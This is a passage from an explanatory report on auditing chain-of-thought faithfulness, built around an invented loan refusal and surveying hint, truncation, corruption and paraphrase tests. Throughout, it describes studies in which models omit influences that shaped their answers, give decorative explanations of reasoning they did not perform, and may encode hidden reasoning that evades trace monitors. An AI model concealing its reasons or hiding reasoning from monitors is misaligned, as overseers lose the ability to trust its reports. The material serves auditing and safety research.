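Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the hint may shape every run while only some traces mention it, or that the model may be faithful only occasionally. They prefer the first reading because only the professor's hint scored much higher with extra samples, and they would expect occasional faithfulness to raise scores similarly for every type of hint. This isn't decisive, because a very low disclosure rate also produces a nearly flat curve. If one trace in 1,000 mentions the hint, faithful@16 is only 1.6%.

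The researchers also ran two other tests on traces that omitted the hint. The first replaced the trace with an ellipsis, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. The second changed the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For the same small model, at least half the traces this test could evaluate contained a step that mattered to the answer. Because their judge was unreliable, the researchers repeated both tests on traces that contained none of the hint's wording, and the findings held.

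These results show that a trace can contribute to the answer while omitting the hint. The causal mediation results described earlier also support this, although the pattern varies. For Qwen-3-32B with metadata hints, traces written with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely, so the hint's effect on the answer didn't come through the trace.

The objection is right that when a trace doesn't mention the hint, this doesn't prove the rest of the trace is false. It is weaker when an auditor is asking whether the trace left something out.

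### When the model cannot answer without a trace

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that hint tests had looked for disclosure in cases where the model didn't need to write out its reasoning. A model can follow a simple hint without a trace, so any trace it writes may only justify an answer it has already reached. If the model can't reach the answer without a trace, they argued, a monitor that reads the trace is much more reliable. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that an undisclosed influence can bias a trace towards some harmful behaviour but can't support complex scheming.

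METR tested the idea by asking each model to work out a clue's answer without a trace. METR called a clue trivial if the model answered correctly at least 99% of the time, and classified it as requiring a trace if the model was correct 1% of the time or less. The three Anthropic clues that METR reused were trivial for every model. METR then wrote harder clues, such as one that required counting the characters in a phrase and adding a number.

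The near-perfect results for these harder clues depend on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A trace passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. When the judge checked only whether the trace mentioned the clue, traces were not reliable even for complex clues. The relaxed standard makes sense for a calculation, because the steps show where the answer came from. But METR lists weighing protected characteristics in a résumé among the simple behaviours that a trace may not reveal.

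*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeats Emmons and colleagues' test on eleven models. With simple hints, every model sometimes followed the hint without disclosing it, at rates that varied about tenfold. With complex hints, the rate of undisclosed following was little higher than the rate expected without a hint, except in Qwen3.5-122B, where it was 17 percentage points higher.

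In October 2026 Bürger and colleagues replied that a model may need a trace to do a task but not to take account of the factor an auditor cares about. In their main test, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid cases from 22 clinical attributes. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without a trace. They then removed one attribute at a time and compared up to 2,000 runs with the attribute to the same number without it.

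The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an attribute labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either as a reason. Some repeated the attribute when listing the patient's details, but the judge did not count this as disclosure.

The model might still have considered the attribute separately from the trace, when it answered. To check, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the attribute and found where the model had settled on a diagnosis. At that point, they added the attribute to the prompt, left the trace unchanged, and had the model answer immediately. This reproduced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine attribute. Most of the influence therefore seems to have come through what the model wrote in the trace, even though the trace didn't report it.

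This is good evidence that a trace can omit an influential factor even when the model needs the trace to reach its answer. But it comes from models with at most 31 billion parameters, and using a patient's sex in a diagnosis is not misconduct. It is also compatible with METR's results, because METR's clues took several steps to work out, whereas a patient's sex can affect a diagnosis without the model writing about it. Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces become reliable once the factor itself requires a long enough stretch of processing. A line about a religious association requires no such work, so even if the lender's model could not decide without a trace, the auditor should not expect the trace to mention the association.

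### What a hint test says about the invented refusal

The 75% score for the branch manager's note measures how often the lender's model reports relying on a planted recommendation from a manager. The rate for religion could be very different. Young's rates ranged from 35.5% to 79.4% depending on the type of hint, and METR found that small changes in how a clue was presented could also change the result. A planted cue should therefore resemble the suspected influence as closely as possible, both in content and in where it appears in the file.

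The auditor also needs to test the whole system that the lender used. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes software that removes a hint if the explanation doesn't credit it. With a perfect judge and a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the model and software together have a disclosure rate of 100%. That figure would not measure disclosure in decisions the model made without the software.

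Even a well-matched disclosure rate only helps the auditor judge how much weight to give to an omission from the trace. In the experiment on synthetic loan applications described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where religion had flipped the decision. If the lender's model behaved the same way, the auditor would find no mention of religion in about 88% of the cases where it mattered, and presumably in nearly all the cases where it didn't, so its omission from the logged trace would barely help to tell the two apart. If the rate were 90%, the same omission would be substantial evidence that the association hadn't mattered. Neither rate shows whether the association influenced this refusal. The auditor can investigate that more directly by removing the line and comparing decisions.

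## Shortening, deleting and corrupting the reasoning

Hint tests look for influences that a trace leaves out. An auditor also needs to know whether the reasons in the trace contributed to the decision. To test this, the auditor can keep the application the same, alter the trace and have the model answer again. If the model gives the same answer without most of its reasoning, the trace may not have mattered much.

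Researchers alter traces in six main ways:

| Test | What the tester does to the trace | What the model then writes |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts it off after a chosen sentence | The answer only |
| Added mistake | Makes one sentence wrong and removes everything after it | The rest of the trace, then the answer |
| Filler | Replaces all of it with dots | The answer only |
| Step deletion | Removes one sentence and keeps the others | The answer only |
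| Single step | Keeps one sentence and removes the others | The answer only |
| Shuffling | Puts the sentences in a random order | The answer only |

Some versions of the mistake test keep the sentences after the inserted mistake, some delete them, and others have the model rewrite them. A model that rewrites them has a chance to correct the mistake.

### Cutting the trace short

Lanham and colleagues ran the truncation test on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 traces per question, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut each trace at every sentence boundary, including before the first sentence, and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it did after the full trace. If the model gives that answer after only one sentence, the answer may have been fixed before the model wrote the rest.

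They condensed the results into a score called the area over the curve. The curve shows how often the answer stays the same as the model receives more of the trace, and the score is the area between that curve and 100%. Suppose a set of four-sentence traces gives these results:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as after the full trace | 60% | 70% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

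The shortfalls from 100% are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0. With straight lines between the points, and each sentence making up a quarter of the trace:

> area = 0.25 × (0.40/2 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0/2) ≈ 0.19

A score of zero means that cutting the trace never changed the answer. Lanham and colleagues calculated the area separately for each length of trace and took a weighted average. If 60% of traces have four sentences and score 0.19, and the other 40% have five and score 0.29, the overall score is 0.23.

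Their scores ranged from 0.02 for easy school science to 0.44 for algebra word problems. Removing the whole trace changed more than 60% of the algebra answers but fewer than 10% of the answers on three sets of science questions. A high score did not mean that the reasoning helped, because a trace can change answers without improving them. A set of logic questions had the second-highest score, 0.26, but traces improved accuracy on it by only one percentage point.

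Larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can often predict the answer confidently without the trace.

### Measuring probabilities instead of answers

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, used a version of truncation that compares the probability of the original answer before and after the cut:

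> score = ln p(answer given question and full trace) − ln p(answer given question and shortened trace)

Suppose a model gives its original answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.90 after the full trace and 0.45 after a shortened one. The score is ln(0.90/0.45), or 0.69, which means the cut halved the probability. In general, a score of s means the probability fell by a factor of eˢ. The original answer may still be the most probable of the four after the cut, so a test that records only the top answer could miss the change. Swaroop and colleagues calculated the score for a cut at each step and averaged the results.

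Before any special training, Qwen3-8B averaged 3.47 on school maths problems and 0.15 on yes-or-no questions, which correspond to typical falls by factors of about 32 and 1.2. The form of the answer probably explains part of the gap. A model guessing between yes and no will still give the original answer about half the time, which limits the score to around 0.69, whereas a model guessing a number will almost never repeat the original. Scores for approve-or-refuse decisions are therefore not comparable with scores for arithmetic.

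Swaroop and colleagues also replaced single steps with irrelevant facts. On maths, this gave Qwen3-8B an average score of 0.43 when the later steps stayed in place and 0.58 when the model rewrote them. Both are far below the 3.47 for truncation, so the model could usually compensate for one damaged step if it had other steps to use.

### Adding mistakes or replacing the trace with dots

For the mistake test, Lanham and colleagues had another model write a wrong version of one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the altered sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

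Scores on this test ranged from 0.07 to 0.52 and were higher than the truncation scores on every set of questions, perhaps because a wrong sentence, unlike a missing one, points the model towards a different answer. The question sets ranked in almost the same order on both tests.

The filler test checks whether a trace helps just by giving the model more computation before it answers, regardless of the trace's content. Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with strings of dots of various lengths and found no gain in accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain why traces helped that model. They used a separate paraphrase test to check whether the exact wording carried hidden information.

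### Deleting, isolating and shuffling steps

Basu and Chakraborty measured the necessity of each step by deleting it and checking whether the answer changed. They also measured sufficiency, the share of steps that reproduce the original answer when shown alone. They expect high necessity and low sufficiency when a model combines its steps to reach an answer.

They tested up to 500 examples per task on ten models that were recent in early 2026. For six of these models, the table gives the percentage of deletions that changed the answer.

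| Model | Film-review sentiment | School maths | News topics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% | 38.6% | Not reported |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% | 76.2% | Not reported |

On the medical questions, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced its answer 88.9% of the time when given only a single step of its reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning with low necessity and high sufficiency "decorative". They conclude that most of these models choose an answer by matching patterns in the question, and that their explanations describe reasoning they did not perform.

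Some of the exceptions are hard to interpret because the model did poorly on the task. MiniMax-M2.5's figure for news topics comes from 42 examples, and the model classified only 31% of them correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four categories. Nemotron-Ultra changed its answer after 88.7% of deletions on maths, but its accuracy was 43%. A model that is close to guessing may change its answer after any change to the prompt. The experiment did not ask the questions again with every step left in, so it has no baseline for how often answers change when nothing is deleted. MiniMax-M2.5's result on film reviews is more convincing because the model classified about 90% of them correctly.

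The software that extracts the answers can also distort these rates. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, an early version counted the word "world" in phrases such as "real-world implications" as a news category. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore appeared to have a necessity rate of 73% and an accuracy of 27%. After they corrected the software, the figures were 3.5% and 86%.

### Corrupting the reasoning of newer models

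In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini inserted errors into the reasoning of eleven Claude and GPT models. For each of 30 problems, Saffarini made four altered versions of the model's own reasoning, each with a different flaw: an arithmetic error, a reversed logical step, a false fact or a missing step. The model had to give the answer that followed from the altered reasoning and a separate answer worked out from scratch.

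Saffarini scored 56.1% of the 1,320 trials as faithful, meaning that the answer followed the corrupted reasoning. The newest models scored 67% to 69%, older ones 50% to 59% and the smallest 35% to 42%. Lanham and colleagues found the opposite, that more capable models depend less on their reasoning, as did Basu and Chakraborty on maths. The format may explain some of the difference, because Saffarini's models were asked to work through the altered reasoning, which tests how well they follow instructions as well as whether they normally rely on their traces. The trials also came from only 30 problems, which is a small sample.

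Only some of the remaining 43.9% of trials were cases of decorative reasoning. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, a companion paper, Saffarini reserves that term for trials in which the error left the answer unchanged although the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. These made up roughly a fifth of the total. When asked whether a corrupted trace contained an error, the models detected it in only 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% of trials without a hint. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a model kept its answer because it had spotted the mistake.

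Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran a larger test on twelve open-weight models. They used OpenAI's o3 to write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They placed the argument at the start of the model's trace and let the model continue. A case counted as faithful only if it met three conditions:

- In the original run, the trace, any explanation and the answer supported the same conclusion, or the model openly justified a change of mind.
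- The run with the flawed argument was consistent in the same way.
- The flawed argument changed the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

They scored only cases in which the inserted argument contradicted the model's original conclusion, and 49.7% of these were unfaithful. The main cause was inconsistency after the insertion. Some models made silent corrections, reaching the right answer without explaining why they had abandoned the flawed argument. The share of faithful cases was lowest for code (24%) and maths (28%), where a model has to fix an error to reach a valid result, and highest for legal decisions (70%).

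The 49.7% covers several kinds of behaviour, not all of them bad. Under the third condition, a model fails even if it identifies the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. An auditor would probably find that behaviour reassuring. GPT-OSS-120B, which scored only 27.5%, often departed from the inserted argument as soon as its own text began. It may have been reacting to reasoning it would not have written itself, a problem that on-policy edits aim to avoid.

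### Which part of the trace matters

Several experiments have tried to locate the part of a trace that influences the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, removed everything after it and measured the effect on the model's confidence. They defined confidence as the margin m by which the model scored the correct answer above the best wrong one:

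> fall in confidence = 100 × (m before − m after) / |m before|

If the margin shrinks from 8 to 2, confidence falls by 75%. If it grows from 8 to 12, the result is −50%.

In three small models, the effect peaked 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. On maths problems with six steps, the fifth step mattered most. Ye and colleagues infer that the steps after the peak contribute little. One model, Gemma-2-9B, got 99% of a set of logic problems right. However, it became more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning contained an error (an average result of −52.5%).

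The peak may partly reflect the experiment's design. Ye and colleagues removed everything after the corrupted step, so the error was always the last reasoning the model processed before answering. Errors at the end of a trace can have a much larger effect than earlier ones. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models the standard worked solutions to school maths problems and corrupted the first, middle or final third. For Qwen2.5-3B, errors in the first or middle third had almost no effect on accuracy, which stayed at 97% to 98%, while errors in the final third reduced it to 21%.

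It would be easy to conclude that the important reasoning comes last. But the solutions ended with a line stating the answer. When Garcia removed that line, corrupting the final third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%. In another experiment, Garcia combined sound or faulty reasoning with a right or wrong final line:

| | Right answer in the final line | Wrong answer in the final line |
|---|---|---|
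| Sound reasoning | 100% correct | 40% correct |
| Faulty reasoning | 95% correct | 2% correct |

The model mostly copied the final line, though larger models did so less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed a wrong final line 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B 1% of the time. Garcia tested nothing larger, so the result doesn't show how the biggest models behave. It still supports removing any stated verdict from a trace before testing it.

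Garcia also recommends measuring how well the model does with the question alone. If it does as well without a trace, auditors can learn nothing about how it uses its reasoning from its resistance to errors in the trace.

### Why testing only correct answers biases the score

Ye and colleagues tested only problems that the models had answered correctly. This keeps a model's inability to do the task from affecting the results, but the score then describes only the problems it answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the resulting bias with arithmetic problems. They changed one intermediate value in each problem and checked whether the model's answer changed to the new correct result. They edited the problem, not the written trace, but the bias arises in the same way.

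GLM-5.3 responded correctly to the change in 507 of 1,000 problems (50.7%). The rate was 58.1% (299 of 515) for problems it had originally answered correctly and 43% for the rest. Leaving out the problems it had originally got wrong therefore raised the score by 7.4 percentage points.

The size of the bias follows from a simple identity. Let A be 1 if the model responds correctly to the change and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't:

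> bias = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Here Cov(A, C) is the covariance, which is positive when A and C tend to occur together. For GLM-5.3 it is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or about 0.038. Dividing by 0.515 gives a bias of 0.074. There is no bias if A and C are unrelated, and the filter would lower the score if they were negatively related.

Difficulty is one reason the two go together. Problems with more operations were harder to solve and harder to update after the change, so keeping only correct answers favours easier problems. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained. Three other models had positive gaps, of 1.6 to 6.0 points, but only the largest was statistically significant.

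Leaving out wrong answers can also hide weaknesses in the tests. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that metrics such as step deletion fail to detect unfaithful traces when models answer incorrectly.

A loan decision has no answer key, but an auditor can introduce a similar bias by testing only the refusals that the lender's staff upheld on review. If staff overturn mostly borderline cases, and the model relies on its trace differently in those cases, the result won't apply to the model's refusals in general.

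### What an unchanged decision leaves open

In the invented refusal, the auditor deletes the sentence about the 43% debt-to-income ratio from the logged trace, keeps the other sentences and has the model generate only the answer again. Refusals fall from 97 in 100 to 95, so the log-probability of refusal falls by ln(0.97/0.95), or about 0.02. This small change does not establish that debt was irrelevant or that the sentence had no effect on the original answer.

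The sample is too small even to show that the sentence had no effect. The 95% range for the change runs from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 3. Detecting a true fall from 97% to 95% would take about 1,500 runs of each version. But more runs would not settle the main question, because several explanations predict the same result.

The stated reasons may be redundant. If the model would refuse because of the ratio, the short employment or the small savings alone, deleting any one of them leaves two that still lead to refusal. Each reason then has a necessity of zero, even though all three support the decision. Another sentence may also repeat the deleted point, for example by calling the applicant's debts high. The auditor can look for redundancy by deleting sentences in groups. A six-sentence trace has 15 pairs to test and 64 possible combinations in all, counting the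 full trace and the empty one.

If the auditor deletes the sentence, the model can still get the ratio from the application, which remains in the prompt alongside the 40% guideline. If the auditor instead changes the ratio in the sentence to 34%, the model may make a silent correction, using the 43% in the application and still refusing. The trace would then seem to have no influence, even though debt had decided the outcome.

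Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge the problem of redundancy but argue that their sufficiency test addresses it, because a model that reproduces the answer from one step alone is not combining several. However, the test leaves the question in the prompt, so the model may be answering from the question instead of the step. In one of their examples, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses seven and she sells the rest for $2 each. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one step finding that nine eggs were left and another multiplying nine by $2 to get $18. It still answered $18 when either step was deleted. With the first step gone, the second still contains the answer, and with the second gone, the model only has to multiply nine by two. Neither deletion shows that the model didn't use both steps when it wrote them. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered $32 without the subtraction, so it needed that step.

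A run with an empty trace would help the auditor interpret the 95 refusals. If the model also refuses about 95 times in 100 with no trace, it doesn't need the text to reach this decision. If it refuses only 50 times, the text as a whole matters, and the sentences left after the deletion are enough to produce nearly the full effect. Neither result would show whether the debt mattered, which the auditor can test only by changing the debt in the application.

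### What a changed decision leaves open

Suppose the auditor changes the ratio in the trace to 34%, adds that this is within the guideline, and finds that refusals drop sharply. This would show that the text can change the decision, but not that the original sentence about debt led to the refusal, because the model might follow almost any confident statement placed in its trace.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) tests what models do when their reasoning conflicts with the evidence. The researchers wrote two versions of the evidence for each question, had the model write a trace for one and then showed it the other. GPT-OSS-20B followed the current evidence in only 24% of cases when it continued directly from the trace, but in 78% when the researchers pasted the same trace into a new request. Part of the difference came from text order, because the new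 request put the evidence last.

Yet when the trace and evidence agreed, removing the trace reduced accuracy by 4.7 percentage points under both arrangements. An auditor relying on a deletion test might therefore have concluded that the model used its reasoning the same way in both. Auditors should put an edited trace back in the same position as the original.

Training can also make a model easier to sway. Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces in which an irrelevant sentence had disrupted the reasoning. Scores for replacing a step then rose by about half to double on maths and by more on yes-or-no questions, with little change in accuracy. The researchers count this as an improvement in faithfulness, but a model that had only learned to give more weight to misplaced sentences would also score higher.

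The auditor can check for this with control edits. One edit could insert an equally abrupt sentence that is irrelevant to credit, such as a note about the branch's opening hours. Another could keep the 43% but misstate something the lender doesn't consider. If refusals fall as much after these edits as after the false ratio, the model is reacting to the interference. If they fall only after the false ratio, the auditor has better evidence that the model uses the trace's information about debt when it decides.

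## Paraphrasing the reasoning

A paraphrase changes the words of a trace but keeps its meaning, so it is a good control for the corruption tests. If a model changes its answer as often after a paraphrase as after a planted mistake, the mistake probably had little effect.

Auditors can also use a paraphrase as a test. A model that relies on the reasoning stated in its trace should give the same answer when that reasoning is reworded. If the answer changes, it may depend on information in the original wording that a reader can't see. Researchers call this encoded reasoning. For example, a model might write a numbered list in one situation and a bulleted list in another, then rely on that difference later in the trace. Lanham and colleagues suggest that training could encourage encoded reasoning if it favours short outputs or discourages the model from stating some of its reasons.

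### How to paraphrase a trace

The audited model shouldn't paraphrase its own trace, because it might preserve any code hidden in its reasoning, and a closely related model might do the same. Readers raised this objection to *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), in which Fabien Roger of Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to paraphrase traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini and reported similar scores with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which comes from a different developer.

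The paraphraser should receive the trace but not the question. Lanham and colleagues withheld the question to keep the paraphrasing model from steering the reasoning towards the right answer. For a loan decision, the auditor would withhold the application and the verdict.

An auditor then has to check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to compare 100 paraphrased traces from each of three subjects with the originals. GPT-5.1 classified 98% as equivalent in science, 93% in maths and 92% in logic. Roger discarded any paraphrase more than 25% longer or shorter than its original, which removed about 10% of the traces.

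Paraphrasing can easily remove expressions of doubt. In one of Roger's examples, Claude works out a correct value and then double-checks it, but the paraphrase replaces the check with a statement that the value is wrong. In an example from von Recum and colleagues, the original contains a question about whether there is a simpler method, and the paraphrase replaces it with a decision to use one. An auditor with a single trace to test should compare the two versions sentence by sentence, including how certain each one sounds.

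The auditor should remove any stated verdict from the trace before resampling the answer, since Garcia found that models often copy it. To avoid this copying, Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each trace and let the model finish its reasoning before answering. However, the model can then rebuild anything the paraphrase destroyed. If the auditor instead paraphrases the whole trace except the verdict and resamples only the answer, the model can't write any new reasoning.

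Whether a paraphrase should keep the trace's formatting depends on the purpose of the test. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) gives a prompt for rewriting the first half of a trace while keeping the layout, even the spaces, as close to the original as possible. That suits a control edit, which should disturb the trace as little as possible. A paraphrase used to look for encoded reasoning should change the layout too, because lists and punctuation could carry the code.

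Finally, the auditor should count changed answers as well as compare accuracy. *perturber* (2026), a paper on software that makes small edits to test questions, describes an edit involving easily confused words. The edit changed about fifty answers per model, but gains and losses cancelled out, so each model's overall accuracy was almost unchanged.

### The 2023 result

Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the first sentence of each trace, then the first two, and so on. On almost all their sets of questions, the model was about as accurate as it was with the original wording. They concluded that the wording was unlikely to encode the information that made traces useful.

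They also plotted how often the model reached its original answer as they paraphrased more of the trace. If the wording contained a code, paraphrasing more sentences would destroy more of it, and the model would have to redo the lost work in its continuation, so the curve would stay flat or fall. If the reasoning was in the stated meaning, a longer paraphrase would preserve more of the original argument, and the curve would rise.

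The curve rose smoothly in most cases, but its early part was slightly flatter for six-sentence traces on algebra and logic questions. Lanham and colleagues argue that even if these traces contained encoded reasoning, it wasn't an important source of accuracy. But truncation had changed the most answers on these same two sets, so a paraphrase test had the most to detect there.

A rising curve is not conclusive either, because later sentences come closer to stating the answer, and agreement could rise even if the paraphrase had destroyed something earlier in the trace. Lanham and colleagues compared the curve with the rate at which two independent traces reach the same answer. A stricter comparison would also have the model continue from the same points in the original wording and measure the gap between the two curves.

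### Results for reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer traces than the model in that experiment and often reconsider earlier steps. Paraphrasing affects these traces in ways unrelated to hidden codes.

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved. They interrupted each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven edits. They then had the model continue eight times from each edited trace, and counted the model as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

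The models usually recovered from every kind of edit, including false facts and unrelated text. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although scores generally remained high. The comparison makes the other edits look less disruptive, though, because they changed a single step, while the paraphrase rewrote everything up to the interruption.

The researchers attribute the fall to fewer expressions of doubt. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences suggested that something earlier was wrong or irrelevant, compared with 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in what the models wrote next. The models had therefore continued in the more confident style. Seven of the nine also wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter on average.

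A further experiment on the logic problems added the word "Wait" after each edit. When the edit came 10% of the way through the reasoning, "Wait" raised the share of robust cases by 3 percentage points after a paraphrase, compared with about 1 point after a wrong step or a false fact. This fits the paper's explanation that paraphrasing removes doubt, which "Wait" would restore. But "Wait" helped far more after unrelated text (about 21 points), so restoring doubt isn't its only effect.

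Roger collected 10,000 correct maths traces from the early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had them paraphrased. He then trained one copy of the underlying model to reason like the originals and another to reason like the paraphrases. On 1,500 attempts at maths problems, the two copies had very similar accuracy.

In the discussion below the post, Roger turned the small gap between them into a rough limit on how much hidden wording could contribute:

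> largest hidden contribution ≈ fall in accuracy / share of the code that paraphrasing destroys

After reading the paraphrases, Roger judged that they must have broken at least 20% of any link between wording and later reasoning. Dividing the gap by 0.2 limits the hidden contribution to about 7 percentage points, whereas having a trace at all added more than 50. The limit grows with the gap, so a 5-point gap would allow a hidden contribution of up to 25 points. Roger wrote that a 5-point gap in a future model would make him very concerned.

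Paraphrasing while the model is still reasoning is a more demanding test. Roger tried this briefly and found it hard to interpret, because asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks cut accuracy by 7% even without paraphrasing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) reports that rewording can moderately reduce performance in models not trained for it. It also cites the system card (safety report) for Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that current models can cope with some kinds of paraphrasing after such training. An auditor can't assume that a lender's model can do the same, because it may not have had this training.

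### Does a changed answer reveal a hidden code?

To see whether a paraphrase test would detect a known code, Liu and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, on traces in which a fixed codebook replaced the numbers and key terms. They used three kinds of puzzle that another small model usually failed without a trace and nearly always solved with one. The need for a trace matters because a model that can answer without one would pass a paraphrase test whatever its trace contained.

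They scored each trace by comparing p, the probability of the original answer after the original trace, with p′, its probability after the paraphrase:

> paraphrasability = (ln p′ − ln p) / −(ln p′ + ln p)

A score near zero means the wording made little difference, and a score near −1 means the answer depended on it. Liu and colleagues report that this score and two others, which test whether the trace and its content are needed, could identify and distinguish the faults they had trained into their models.

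The formula exaggerates small changes in answers that were almost certain. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of refusal from 0.97 to 0.91, the score is −0.51. The same 6-point fall from 0.60 to 0.54 gives only −0.09. An auditor should report both probabilities along with the score, and compare scores only between decisions that began at similar probabilities.

Outside such experiments, an answer may change because the paraphraser dropped a fact or a doubt, or because the unfamiliar style distracted the model. Paraphrases are usually off-policy edits, which models process differently from their own text. Von Recum and colleagues could tell paraphrased traces from originals with up to 99.6% accuracy using only the model's internal activity. To narrow down the cause, the auditor can restore the lost doubts one at a time, or use a different paraphraser, and see whether the original answer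 returns.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) examines the method Roger used, training on paraphrased traces. The paraphraser must preserve the meaning and destroy any hidden signal. If performance does not drop, either there was no hidden signal or the signal survived paraphrasing and the newly trained model learned it. The paper shows that paraphrasing can fail this way, but not that it always does.

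Some evidence suggests that elaborate codes are rare. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) finds that models learn to hide a message in ordinary-looking text more easily than they learn to reason in such text. In an earlier study it cites, the best hidden reasoning by leading models was tracking one yes-or-no value through a few updates. This is less reassuring for a loan decision than for a long proof, because one yes-or-no value can convey a refusal.

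### Using a paraphrase as a control

In the invented refusal, the auditor tests whether the model uses the trace's statement that the applicant has been in the current job for eight months. The auditor prepares two rewordings of that sentence, identical except that one says "eight months" and the other "eight years". The rest of the trace stays the same, and the model generates only a new answer.

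| Version of the sentence | Refusals in 100 runs | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 97 | 3 |
| Reworded, with "eight months" | 91 | 9 |
| Reworded, with "eight years" | 88 | 12 |

The harmless rewording produced 9 approvals, so the best estimate is that the mistake added only 3 of the 12. Most of the 12 would probably have occurred after any rewording of that sentence. Without the control, the auditor might have attributed all 12 to the mistake.

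Even those 3 could be due to chance. The 95% range for the difference between the two rewordings is about −5 to 11 percentage points, so the mistake may have had no effect or may have caused most of the approvals. The auditor would need about 1,600 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

The control has to match the corruption in size and position. If the auditor had paraphrased the whole trace but put the mistake in only one sentence, the control would have disturbed the model more than the corruption did, and the mistake's effect would have seemed smaller than it was. Pan and Pan apply the same principle to the problem, with "placebo" edits that leave its meaning intact.

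A single rewording may also be unrepresentative, so the auditor could write ten pairs of rewordings and draw ten answers after each version. If all 9 approvals in the control came from the same rewording, that rewording probably changed the meaning, perhaps by dropping the "only" in "only eight months". Answers drawn after the same rewording are not independent, so the analysis has to compare results across rewordings. Treating the 100 answers as separate trials could make the range too narrow.

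### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the refusal rate stays at 97% after the auditor paraphrases the whole trace in ten ways. This is good evidence that the refusal doesn't depend on the features of the wording that changed. It doesn't show that the trace influenced the refusal, because a model that had decided from the application alone would pass too. The auditor should therefore run the empty-trace test first.

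Some information can also survive a paraphrase. Von Recum and colleagues told their paraphraser to keep every detail and the order of the steps, so a code based on which facts the model mentions or in what order would survive. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* notes that training could lead a model to encode its reasoning in the meaning of a text, and that even very strong paraphrasing can't rule out hidden reasoning.

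A pass also does not reveal reasons that the trace omits. If the religious association shaped the invented trace without appearing in it, an accurate paraphrase would leave it out too, and the model would probably refuse again. This may be one reason paraphrasing performed poorly when *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to identify individual unfaithful traces. Paraphrasing scored between 20 and 52 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

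## Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen point

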